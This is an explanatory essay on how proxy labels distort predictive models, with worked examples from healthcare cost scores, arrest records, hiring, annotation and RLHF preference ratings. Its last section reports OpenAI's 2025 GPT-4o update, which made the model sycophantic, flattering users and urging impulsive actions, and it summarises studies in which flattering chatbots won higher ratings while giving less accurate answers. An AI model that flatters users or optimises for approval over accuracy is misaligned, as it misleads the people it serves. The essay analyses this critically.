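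To estimate the effect on selection, a simulation replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

There were reasons to choose cost as the label. Care management programmes aim partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used models by how well they predicted costs. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden deterioration that puts people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total spending also includes planned operations that care nurses could not prevent. Describing the nurses' work in the use-case definition would have made total cost look less suitable before anyone compared racial groups.

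Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the label. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. "Avoidable costs" were those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and "chronic conditions" was the number of conditions that flared up during the year. The table gives the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

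| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the differences were modest. The model trained on chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs, and the Black share of its patients was nearly twice as high. Models trained on different labels can therefore look about equally accurate and still select quite different people.

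The 26.7% is well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably because the simulation swapped people in one direction only and used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to forecast from the previous year's claims. The lower figure is a better guide to what changing the label could achieve at this hospital.

The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and it assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. The developer then used spending as a measure of need. Better labels measure need more accurately, but none of the three used in the retraining shows whether the sickest patients gain the most from a nurse's help. To find that out, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

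Doctors' judgment did little to correct the selection. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If patients had been enrolled at random at the same rates within each band of risk scores, 18.3% would have been Black, which is not a statistically significant difference. If the patients with the worst predicted health within each band had been chosen, the share would have been 26.9%. Adding a human reviewer therefore does little to fix a bad label when the score determines which patients the reviewer considers.

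### What has changed since the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

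Government Technology reported that New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group in October 2019 about the product, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Two competitors also responded, Arcadia by assuring customers that its own score did not rely solely on cost, and Milliman by publishing a paper in 2020 on testing its risk models for racial bias.

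A buyer still can't infer the label from an assurance like Arcadia's, since a score that does not rely solely on cost could rely on it heavily. It is also unclear how many health systems still rank patients by predicted spending, and some may not know whether they do. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a 2021 guide for health organisations by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, includes a hypothetical manager who says that a "risk engine" predicts risk. Only the vendor's promotional material shows that it predicts a year's medical spending.

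Under the guide's procedure, an organisation first describes the "ideal target", the quantity that would best guide the decision, and then identifies the "actual target", the column the model predicts. In the researchers' experience, a mismatch between the two causes bias far more often than poor performance on the right target. They report similar mismatches in finance and in criminal justice, where arrests are used to measure crime. Later work has made the comparison more routine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls for protocols to assess a target's validity.

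Using a proxy label also changes which inputs a model should use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that the common practice of adding every input that improves accuracy on the proxy can worsen predictions of the true outcome. This can happen when an input is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other, after allowing for the remaining inputs. For example, suppose people who live far from a clinic have slightly greater medical needs than people nearby with the same diagnoses, but visit less and so cost less. Including distance will then improve a forecast of costs but worsen the selection of people in need, so the developer should leave it out, although the test score will fall.

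Other research tries to compare labels before a team commits to one. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability*, revisited three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A comparison of that size is small enough to run early, but it can only rank labels that someone has already proposed.

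The replacement labels also have weaknesses. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that recorded diagnoses depend on clinicians' judgment and on resources, and that proxy outcomes may reflect access to care. A patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded chronic conditions. If Black patients at the hospital saw doctors less often than equally sick white patients, the count of conditions would understate their illness, and the true gap could be larger than the researchers measured.

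### When no label fits

Sometimes every candidate comes apart from the construct in a way that matters for the decision. The developer then has four options.

The most obvious approach is to combine several labels, as the manufacturer did with health and cost. This helps when each label covers a different part of the construct, or when their errors partly cancel out. It does not help much with an error they share. If spending and recorded diagnoses both fall when people have trouble reaching a doctor, so does their average. Choosing the weights also requires a judgment about what matters. A care company that gave equal weight to competence and staying in the job could give the same score to a careless assistant who stays and a careful one who leaves. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each outcome and combining the predictions at the end, which lets managers see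 and change the weights.

A developer can also collect a new label. The care company could send trained assessors to watch a few hundred assistants at work three months after they start. The assessors would use the same list of tasks in every home. A missing measure of competence is arguably one of the data gaps that Article 10(2)(h) requires a provider to identify and address. New measurements cost money, and people may have good reasons to refuse them. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a learning platform, did not want to take up more of pupils' time with tests. The team predicted reading ability from an early lesson in the software and checked the predictions against test scores from the small fraction of schools that had them. A small set of good measurements can show whether a more readily available label is usable, even if the set is too small to train a model.

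Narrowing the claim is easier. Total spending is a good label for a hospital that wants to forecast next year's budget. The care company could likewise keep its forecast of who will leave and drop any claim about competence, which managers would judge at interview. It would also have to change how it uses the forecast, because if managers interview only the ten applicants least likely to leave, the forecast still determines which competent people get an interview. The company could instead show managers the forecast after the interviews, or use it only to plan how many people to recruit.

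The last option is not to build the system. One interviewee, a data scientist, had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, and the project had strong support. Then the data scientist realised that doctors had ordered the tests for patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team found no workaround and gave up. The data scientist learned only afterwards about case-control methods, biostatistical techniques that suited the problem, so it is worth asking a specialist before abandoning a project. If the care company does so and still has no label it can defend, its managers can continue to read the application forms.

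## How to find out what recorded outcomes leave out

A label can match the construct well in principle and still miss most of the cases it names. Giving a resident the wrong medicine would be a reasonable sign that a care assistant lacks competence, but the care company's files show only the mistakes that became incident reports. For that to happen, someone has to notice the mistake, a manager has to decide that it counts as an incident, and someone has to write it down. A developer can trace almost any recorded outcome back through the same steps.

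Suppose day staff at one home make 100 such mistakes in a year. Colleagues notice 50, the manager treats 40 of those as incidents, and the office enters 30. Night staff also make 100 mistakes, but they mostly work alone, so colleagues notice only 10. If the manager and the office pass on the same proportions as before, 8 count as incidents and 6 reach the files. The records show five times as many mistakes by day as by night. Every report is accurate, so checking the files for errors would find nothing wrong.

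At each step, the developer needs to know who acted, what could have stopped them, and whether that differed between the people the model will compare. The manager and the office staff can explain their own steps. Noticing a mistake is harder to investigate because people can't describe the mistakes they missed, so the developer needs a second source, such as a count of the tablets left in the medicine cupboard. The developer should also look for reports made when there was no mistake, since a resident may have hidden a tablet that the assistant handed over correctly.

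### Detection that differs between groups

Crime records pass through the same steps, and researchers have studied them closely. If two districts each have 1,000 people, of whom 10% commit an offence in a given year, then each district has 100 offenders. If police detect 20% of the offenders in the first district and 40% in the second, the records show 20 offenders in the first and 40 in the second.

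A model trained on these records will rate people in the second district as twice as risky. Testing it on records held back from training won't reveal the error, because those records contain the same gap. If the model uses only where each person lives, it ranks a randomly chosen arrested person above a randomly chosen person with no arrest about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The same measure calculated for actual offending would be 50%, no better than chance, but the developer can calculate only the first figure. If police had detected 30% of offenders in both districts, the records would understate offending but would still correctly show that the districts were equal.

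Neil and Zanger-Tishler write in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024) that most tests for racial bias in criminal risk tools effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by counting only arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined whether that works, using police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

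| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

A tool that predicts any violent re-arrest will understate the risk from someone likely to commit rape compared with someone equally likely to commit an assault, because rape is less likely to lead to an arrest.

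Across Tennessee, the share of simple assaults that led to an arrest was 20 percentage points lower for Black offenders than for white offenders, and most of that gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. A tool trained on re-arrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate re-offending among people who resemble offenders in Memphis.

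Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Record-keeping could also explain part of the variation in arrest rates, because an agency that leaves out incidents without an arrest will seem to make an arrest for nearly every offence. The data cannot show which of these causes are responsible. They also leave out offences the police never heard about, and only about two in five violent victimisations in the United States were reported to the police in 2019. If half of the reported offences led to an arrest, as with simple assault before the researchers narrowed their sample, police would make an arrest for roughly one violent offence in five.

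For other crimes, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines data from COMPAS, a risk tool used in Florida, and finds a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded re-offending between otherwise similar Black and white people. It defines the whole gap as bias, which is a strong assumption because people who look alike in the data may differ in ways nobody recorded. Because detection varies so much by place and offence, developers should not expect a single correction for race to fix arrest data.

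Biased detection also affects the model's inputs, since a person's criminal history is a list of earlier arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, explains why this can make neighbourhood a harmful input. Suppose that repeat offenders in each of the two districts commit five offences a year on average, that their individual rates follow the same exponential distribution, and that offences and arrests occur at random. Two of these offenders, one from each district, were each arrested twice last year.

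| | First district (20% detected) | Second district (40% detected) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Best estimate of offences per year | 7.5 | 5 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.5 | 2 |

If two people in different districts each have two arrests, the one in the district where police miss more offences has probably committed more. The other will probably have more arrests next year, because police there miss fewer offences. Adding the district to the model therefore improves its forecast of arrests but moves its estimate of offending in the wrong direction.

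The researchers also tried this with 25,918 felony cases from one large US county. They trained two models to predict re-arrest, one from age and past arrests and the other from those plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had re-offended, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and worse when they assumed that such people offended sufficiently more. The experiment can't show whether this county should use location, but developers can use the same method to vary the assumption they are least sure of and check whether their choice of inputs still holds. If the label differed from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, they would have no reason to leave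 any inputs out.

To estimate how often offences are detected, a developer needs a source that does not depend on the police. The same paper describes a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped. Another study, in Seattle, used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a way to estimate the number of unobserved offences and so measure how the gap between crimes and arrests affects risk tools. Surveys of victims and offenders also have gaps, but these are unlikely to match the gaps in arrest data exactly.

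A developer can also switch to an outcome that is easier to detect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, expresses more confidence in studies that predict whether defendants miss a court date, because detecting a missed date depends less on police resources. However, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that failure to appear may also be a poor measure of new criminal activity. Missed court dates are a good label for deciding whom to remind about a hearing, but they don't help much in predicting who will commit a robbery.

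Medical records also leave out undiagnosed illness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that illness goes undiagnosed in vulnerable groups because they receive worse care and face barriers to access.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Unlike the offences that police miss, a rejected applicant's performance in the job never took place, so even perfect record-keeping could not capture it. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, introduced the term "selective labels" for outcomes of this kind. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if a judge released the defendant. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists medical diagnosis, child protection, education and tax audits among the other fields with this problem.

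A simple calculation shows how much such records leave open. Suppose the care company hires 40% of its applicants, and 20% of those it hires fail in the job. It wants to know what share of all applicants would fail. Let r be the unknown failure rate among the 60% it rejected:

failure rate among all applicants = 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × r = 0.08 + 0.60 × r

The answer is 8% if no rejected applicant would have failed (r = 0) and 68% if all of them would have (r = 1). Without further assumptions, the company knows only that the true figure lies in this range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the general rule that the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, so here it is 60 percentage points. Having ten times as many applicants would not narrow the range if the company still hired 40% of them.

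To narrow the range, the company has to assume something about the people it rejected.

| Added assumption | Failure rate among rejected applicants | Failure rate among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 8% to 68% |
| Managers choose at least as well as chance | 20% to 100% | 20% to 68% |
| The odds of failure among rejected applicants are between half and double those among hired ones | 11% to 33% | 15% to 28% |
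| Both of the above | 20% to 33% | 20% to 28% |
| Rejected applicants would fail exactly as often as hired ones | 20% | 20% |

The table shows the trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", in which stronger assumptions produce more precise conclusions that people have less reason to believe. If the company had evidence that interviews help, it could defend the assumption that managers choose at least as well as chance, though managers who favour applicants like themselves might choose worse than chance.

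The limit on the odds comes from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026). Among hired assistants, the odds of failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Halving and doubling these odds gives 0.125 and 0.5, or failure rates of about 11% and 33%. Mansouri applies the limit to people with the same recorded characteristics, whereas the table applies it to all applicants at once. In both cases, the developer has to choose the limit using knowledge from outside the data. A developer with no particular reason for choosing "double" should also report the results for three or four times the odds.

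The assumption in the last row is a simple form of what statisticians call "missing at random". Developers usually apply it within groups of people with matching records, assuming, for example, that a rejected applicant would do as well as a hired one who gave the same answers on the form. This fails if managers respond to something that isn't on the form, such as an applicant's rudeness to a resident during a visit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore obtains only ranges for some measures of a model's performance when decision-makers see more than the records contain. It obtains single values when the data are missing at random and every kind of person has some chance of selection.

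The care company's managers had always turned away applicants who could not work nights, so there are no hired assistants who gave the same answer to compare them with. A statistical correction that gives extra weight to underrepresented people cannot help, because there are no recorded outcomes for this group to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything relevant.

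Comparing decision-makers can narrow the range of possible outcome rates. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records are consistent with survival probabilities of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If their patients are alike, the true probability must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The care company could compare strict and lenient managers in the same way, but only if similar people apply to their homes. If the ranges did not overlap, the company would know that the applicants differed, unless small samples had produced the gap by chance.

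Even a wide range can correct a misleading figure. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, combined test results from Illinois, New York and Italy with assumptions about untested people. They could give only a range for the infection rate, but they concluded that infections might be substantially more common than reported and that the fatality rate among infected people in Italy was substantially lower than reported.

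### Judging a new tool on old decisions

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model would make better decisions than people do. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes working on loan decisions as a graduate student. Repayment records showed whether the model was right when it would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but there were no such records when it would have approved a loan that the officer refused.

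Suppose managers at the care company hired 40 of 100 applicants, and 8 of them failed. A tool would also have picked 40, including 25 whom the managers hired, and 3 of those 25 failed. A developer who tests the tool only on people with recorded outcomes will report a failure rate of 12%, below the managers' 20%. But the tool also picked 15 people whom the managers rejected, and they have no recorded outcomes. Its true failure rate could be anywhere from 7.5% (3 in 40) to 45% (18 in 40), so the developer cannot tell from the records whether the tool is better or worse than the managers.

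Developers can check whether the missing outcomes are recorded somewhere else. A hospital may not know what happened to patients who later went to a different hospital, but the other hospital does. Mansouri studied a way to choose which outcomes to recover first, starting with those where the missing label could change the model's measured error most per unit of cost. The experiments used loans with known repayments, some of which Mansouri hid. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large errors, compared with 16% when labels were recovered at random. The gain depends on the chosen limit on the odds and applies to one particular measure of error, but the same approach should work for other records that an organisation can retrieve.

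The company can't look up how a rejected applicant would have done in a year as a care assistant, because the applicant didn't get the job. To find out, it would have to hire some people its managers would normally turn away. In care work it would need to exclude anyone who might be unsafe, so the results would apply only to the people it was willing to try.

### Outcomes that the decision changed

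Even complete records can mislead if people acted to prevent the event the model is supposed to predict. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital with a certain warning sign, and 30% of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat 800 of them, which cuts their risk to 10%. The hospital then records 80 deteriorations among the treated patients and 60 among the other 200, or 14% overall. If doctors treat none of the patients without the sign, and 15% of them deteriorate, a model trained on these records will associate the sign with a slightly lower risk.

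The model's forecast is correct as long as doctors keep treating these patients. If the hospital uses the model's scores to decide whom to treat, patients with the sign will seem to need less help, and their risk will return to 30% when treatment stops. A model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can have the same problem if doctors have already given antibiotics to the patients who looked most ill.

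To avoid this, a developer has to define the label as the outcome under a particular decision, such as "would deteriorate if untreated". Each patient has one possible outcome with treatment and one without it, but the records can contain only one of them. Manski applies the same bounds here as for missing outcomes. The hospital knows what happened without treatment to only 200 of the 1,000 patients, 60 of whom deteriorated, so based on the records alone, the risk if all 1,000 went untreated could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. In this example, the 30% rate among untreated patients happens to match the untreated risk for the whole group. In practice, doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so the rate among untreated patients would usually be too low.

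Lending is simpler than medical treatment in one respect, as D'Amour's account shows. An applicant who never receives a loan cannot default on it, so the lender knows in advance that refusing a loan rules out a default. A hospital does not know in advance how a patient will fare either with or without a treatment. According to Manski, perhaps the only setting where researchers agree that the unseen outcomes are missing at random is a randomised experiment in which everyone follows their assigned treatment and nobody drops out. Without such an experiment, a developer should at least obtain dated records of who received which treatment, because final outcomes alone cannot show that the problem exists.

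How people reach a decision can also change the outcome. D'Amour discusses a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing human and AI decisions. The framework assumes that an outcome depends on the decision and not on how anyone reached it. That assumption may not hold at the care company. A manager who hires someone despite a forecast that they will leave early might offer them only the unpopular shifts, and they might leave because of those shifts. Another manager might arrange a mentor, and a person who would have left might stay. The records would make the forecast look right in the first case and wrong in the second.

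Later training data then include these effects. If police move patrols towards the second district because the model rates it as riskier, detection might fall to 10% in the first district and rise to 50% in the second. The next year's records would show 10 offenders in the first district and 50 in the second, a ratio of five to one instead of two to one, although offending had not changed.

### Why more records of the same kind cannot settle the matter

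The two districts also illustrate the equation that Mukundan and colleagues use. The records establish how often each combination of recorded facts occurs, such as living in the first district and having no arrest, but they put no limit on how likely it is that someone with that combination committed an offence.

At least three accounts fit records of 20 and 40 offenders, if police arrest nobody by mistake.

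| Account | Offenders in each district | Share detected | Offenders with no arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending is equal | 100 and 100 | 20% and 40% | 80 and 60 |
| Detection is equal | 50 and 100 | 40% and 40% | 30 and 60 |
| The first district has more offending | 200 and 100 | 10% and 40% | 180 and 60 |

The accounts differ in the last column, which concerns people about whom the police recorded nothing. If a developer collected records for twice as many people and the rates stayed the same, every number of offenders in the table would double and all three accounts would still fit the records. The larger data set would only make the estimated arrest rates, 2% in one district and 4% in the other, more precise.

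Mukundan and colleagues say that what the data can establish depends on the target and on the assumptions a developer can justify. This limits the argument, which might otherwise seem to rule out all data, since some hidden quality could lie behind any of it. Arrest records are enough to forecast arrests, as long as policing stays the same. The problem arises when someone treats the forecast as a measure of offending.

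Training may still produce a single answer, because developers often build in a preference for simpler models, but that preference doesn't show that the answer is true. Equal detection is arguably the simplest account in the table, since it needs one detection rate instead of two, but actual policing need not be simple. Manski makes the same objection to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. He knows of no serious basis for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

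The developer needs different evidence to choose between the accounts. A survey that asked residents of both districts about offences against them could help, although some offenders come from elsewhere and some victims will not answer. If no such evidence is available, Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the proposed action is justified under all the remaining accounts. A support programme with 100 places for offenders in the second district would be justified under all three accounts in the table. Paying for it by halving the first district's programme would be justified only if detection were equal in the two districts.

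## What labels made by people or by other models measure

In annotation, someone reads a text or looks at a picture and assigns it a category or a score. Developers use annotation when nobody has recorded what they want to predict, such as whether a comment is insulting or which of two answers is more helpful. Unlike labels based on events, such as arrests, complaints or missed court dates, these labels record a judgement, and the developer has to assume that the judgement reflects the construct.

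### How an annotation arises

The care company's application form asks people to describe a time when someone refused their help. The company wants a model to score new answers for patience, so it pays five people to read old answers and mark each one "patient" or "not patient". The company has already assumed that a few written sentences can show patience and not just writing skill. Each later step adds another assumption.

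| Step | What the company does | What it now assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tells raters to choose "patient" if the writer stayed calm | Patience in care work means staying calm |
| Annotators | Mostly uses office staff | People who have never done the job can recognise patience in it |
| Interface | Offers two buttons and no "can't tell" | Every answer contains enough to judge |
| Combining rule | Keeps the majority's choice | Raters in the minority made a mistake |

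A labeling interface can record opinions that raters don't hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people regularly answered questions they had no view on. When a survey adds an "I don't know" option, the answers change dramatically. If the interface has only two buttons, a rater who can't tell whether an applicant was patient still produces a label, and it looks the same as all the others.

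The combining rule discards information too. Suppose three of the raters work in the office and two used to be care assistants.

| Answer | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Carer 1 | Carer 2 | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | patient |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | patient |
| C | no | no | no | yes | yes | not patient |
| D | no | no | no | no | no | not patient |

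Two of the five raters rejected answer B, yet it gets the same label as A and the opposite label to C, which had only one fewer vote in favour. The last column also doesn't show who disagreed. The office staff decide every label, and the two people who know the work are outvoted whenever they disagree. With three former care assistants and two office workers, B and C would have swapped labels. A model trained on the last column learns the office staff's idea of patience, so the company should at least keep the individual ratings and record who gave them.

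If the company used only office staff, all five raters might agree on every answer, but the labels would be no better, because the raters could all be rewarding tidy spelling. Mukundan and colleagues point out that indicators may agree because they share a bias or a convention. In their view, agreement supports validity only if there is also a substantive explanation of why the indicators measure the intended quality.

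### Toxicity labels and dialect

Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments, learn from annotated text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, both labelled by paid online workers. They used a word-based model to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In the smaller collection, this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42.

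They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English typical of white users. The original annotators had judged all of these tweets inoffensive, so the classifier added its own errors to any in the labels.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the false alarms on tweets in African American English, because the classifier was right about 94% of those tweets and 88% of the others. Accuracy could be that high with so many false alarms only if annotators had marked nearly nine in ten of the test tweets in the dialect as offensive. That share was probably high partly because the tweets were collected by searching Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech.

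Sap and colleagues tested how much the labels depended on the task by having new workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw the likely dialect, and some were asked to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English.

| What workers saw or considered | "Yes, offensive to me" | "Yes, could offend someone" |
|---|---|---|
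| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race of the writer | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend someone, a rate many developers would accept. But the share of "yes" answers fell by nearly a third when workers thought about who wrote the tweet, and it differed just as much between the two questions. The experiment can't show which ratings are right. Some workers may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white. A developer who wants to know whether a message would offend its recipients would do better to ask people like them.

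Labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study, also led by Sap, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The problem persists in later classifiers. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran 10,000 texts in each dialect through toxic-bert, a publicly available classifier, and found average toxicity scores of 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. Part of that gap could come from differences in subject matter, since the texts were not translations of each other.

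### Emotion labels

An annotator who labels a photograph of a frowning person "angry" records how the expression looks to an observer. The person may have been concentrating or facing the sun. Ten annotators might all choose "angry" because they share the convention that frowns mean anger. A developer who claims that a system trained on such labels detects anger is also assuming that faces reliably show what people feel in the setting where the system will run.

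EU lawmakers doubted that assumption enough to restrict the use itself. Mukundan and colleagues note that recital 44 of the AI Act identifies scientific limitations in systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as images of faces. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits the use of these systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unless an exception applied, the care company could not install cameras to judge from assistants' faces who is becoming irritable, even if it wrote down the measurement assumption.

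The ban's biometric scope appears to leave out emotions inferred from written text. Annotators also disagree a great deal about these emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people who chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". All the annotators agreed on only 13.6% of the comments. On 6.3%, no two of them chose the same label, so any single "correct" emotion for those comments is arbitrary. For example, one reader may reasonably interpret a sarcastic remark as amused and another as annoyed.

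### Preference ratings and momentary approval

Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method assumes that people choose the more helpful answer, but they usually choose before acting on either one, so their choices may measure how pleasing an answer is to read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors of this kind, a preference for longer answers and one for fluent answers that are wrong.

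In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with users. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

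OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations did not track sycophancy, and a small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

The trial with users was a weak check on the training because it relied on much the same measurement. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.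 This should help with answers that people come to regret, but people can remain satisfied with bad advice even after a year.

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. Experiments provide better evidence that people can approve of answers that don't help them. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. Those who got the endorsing version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, but they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship and 25% more convinced that they had been right. A developer relying on the ratings would have concluded that the endorsing version was better.

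Similarly, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four sets of instructions. Under repeated challenges from a user who supported a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version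 3.7 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.5, and they trusted the accurate version less than the one with no special instructions. The study shows that a high rating is poor evidence of accuracy. It doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the participants never saw the accuracy test and the accurate version may simply have had a colder tone.

Research from Meta suggests that training data may be less skewed than these experiments imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored how much answers agreed with the user in three public preference datasets. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

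| Collection | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, choosing as if they had made the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Some of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because people should prefer agreement when the user is right. But the last column shows that people on the public website favoured agreement with invalid claims by a wide margin, while annotators recruited to represent diverse values slightly favoured disagreement. The collections differ in their questions as well as their annotators, so the table can't show what caused the difference. But "people prefer this answer" evidently means something different in each collection, so a developer who uses one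 should state who chose the answers and what they were told to do.

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the ratings always express a preference. In one collection, the same person rated an exchange of "Hello" and a stock greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, a person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety system 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version of the same request 0. These are extreme cases, but when people rated pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

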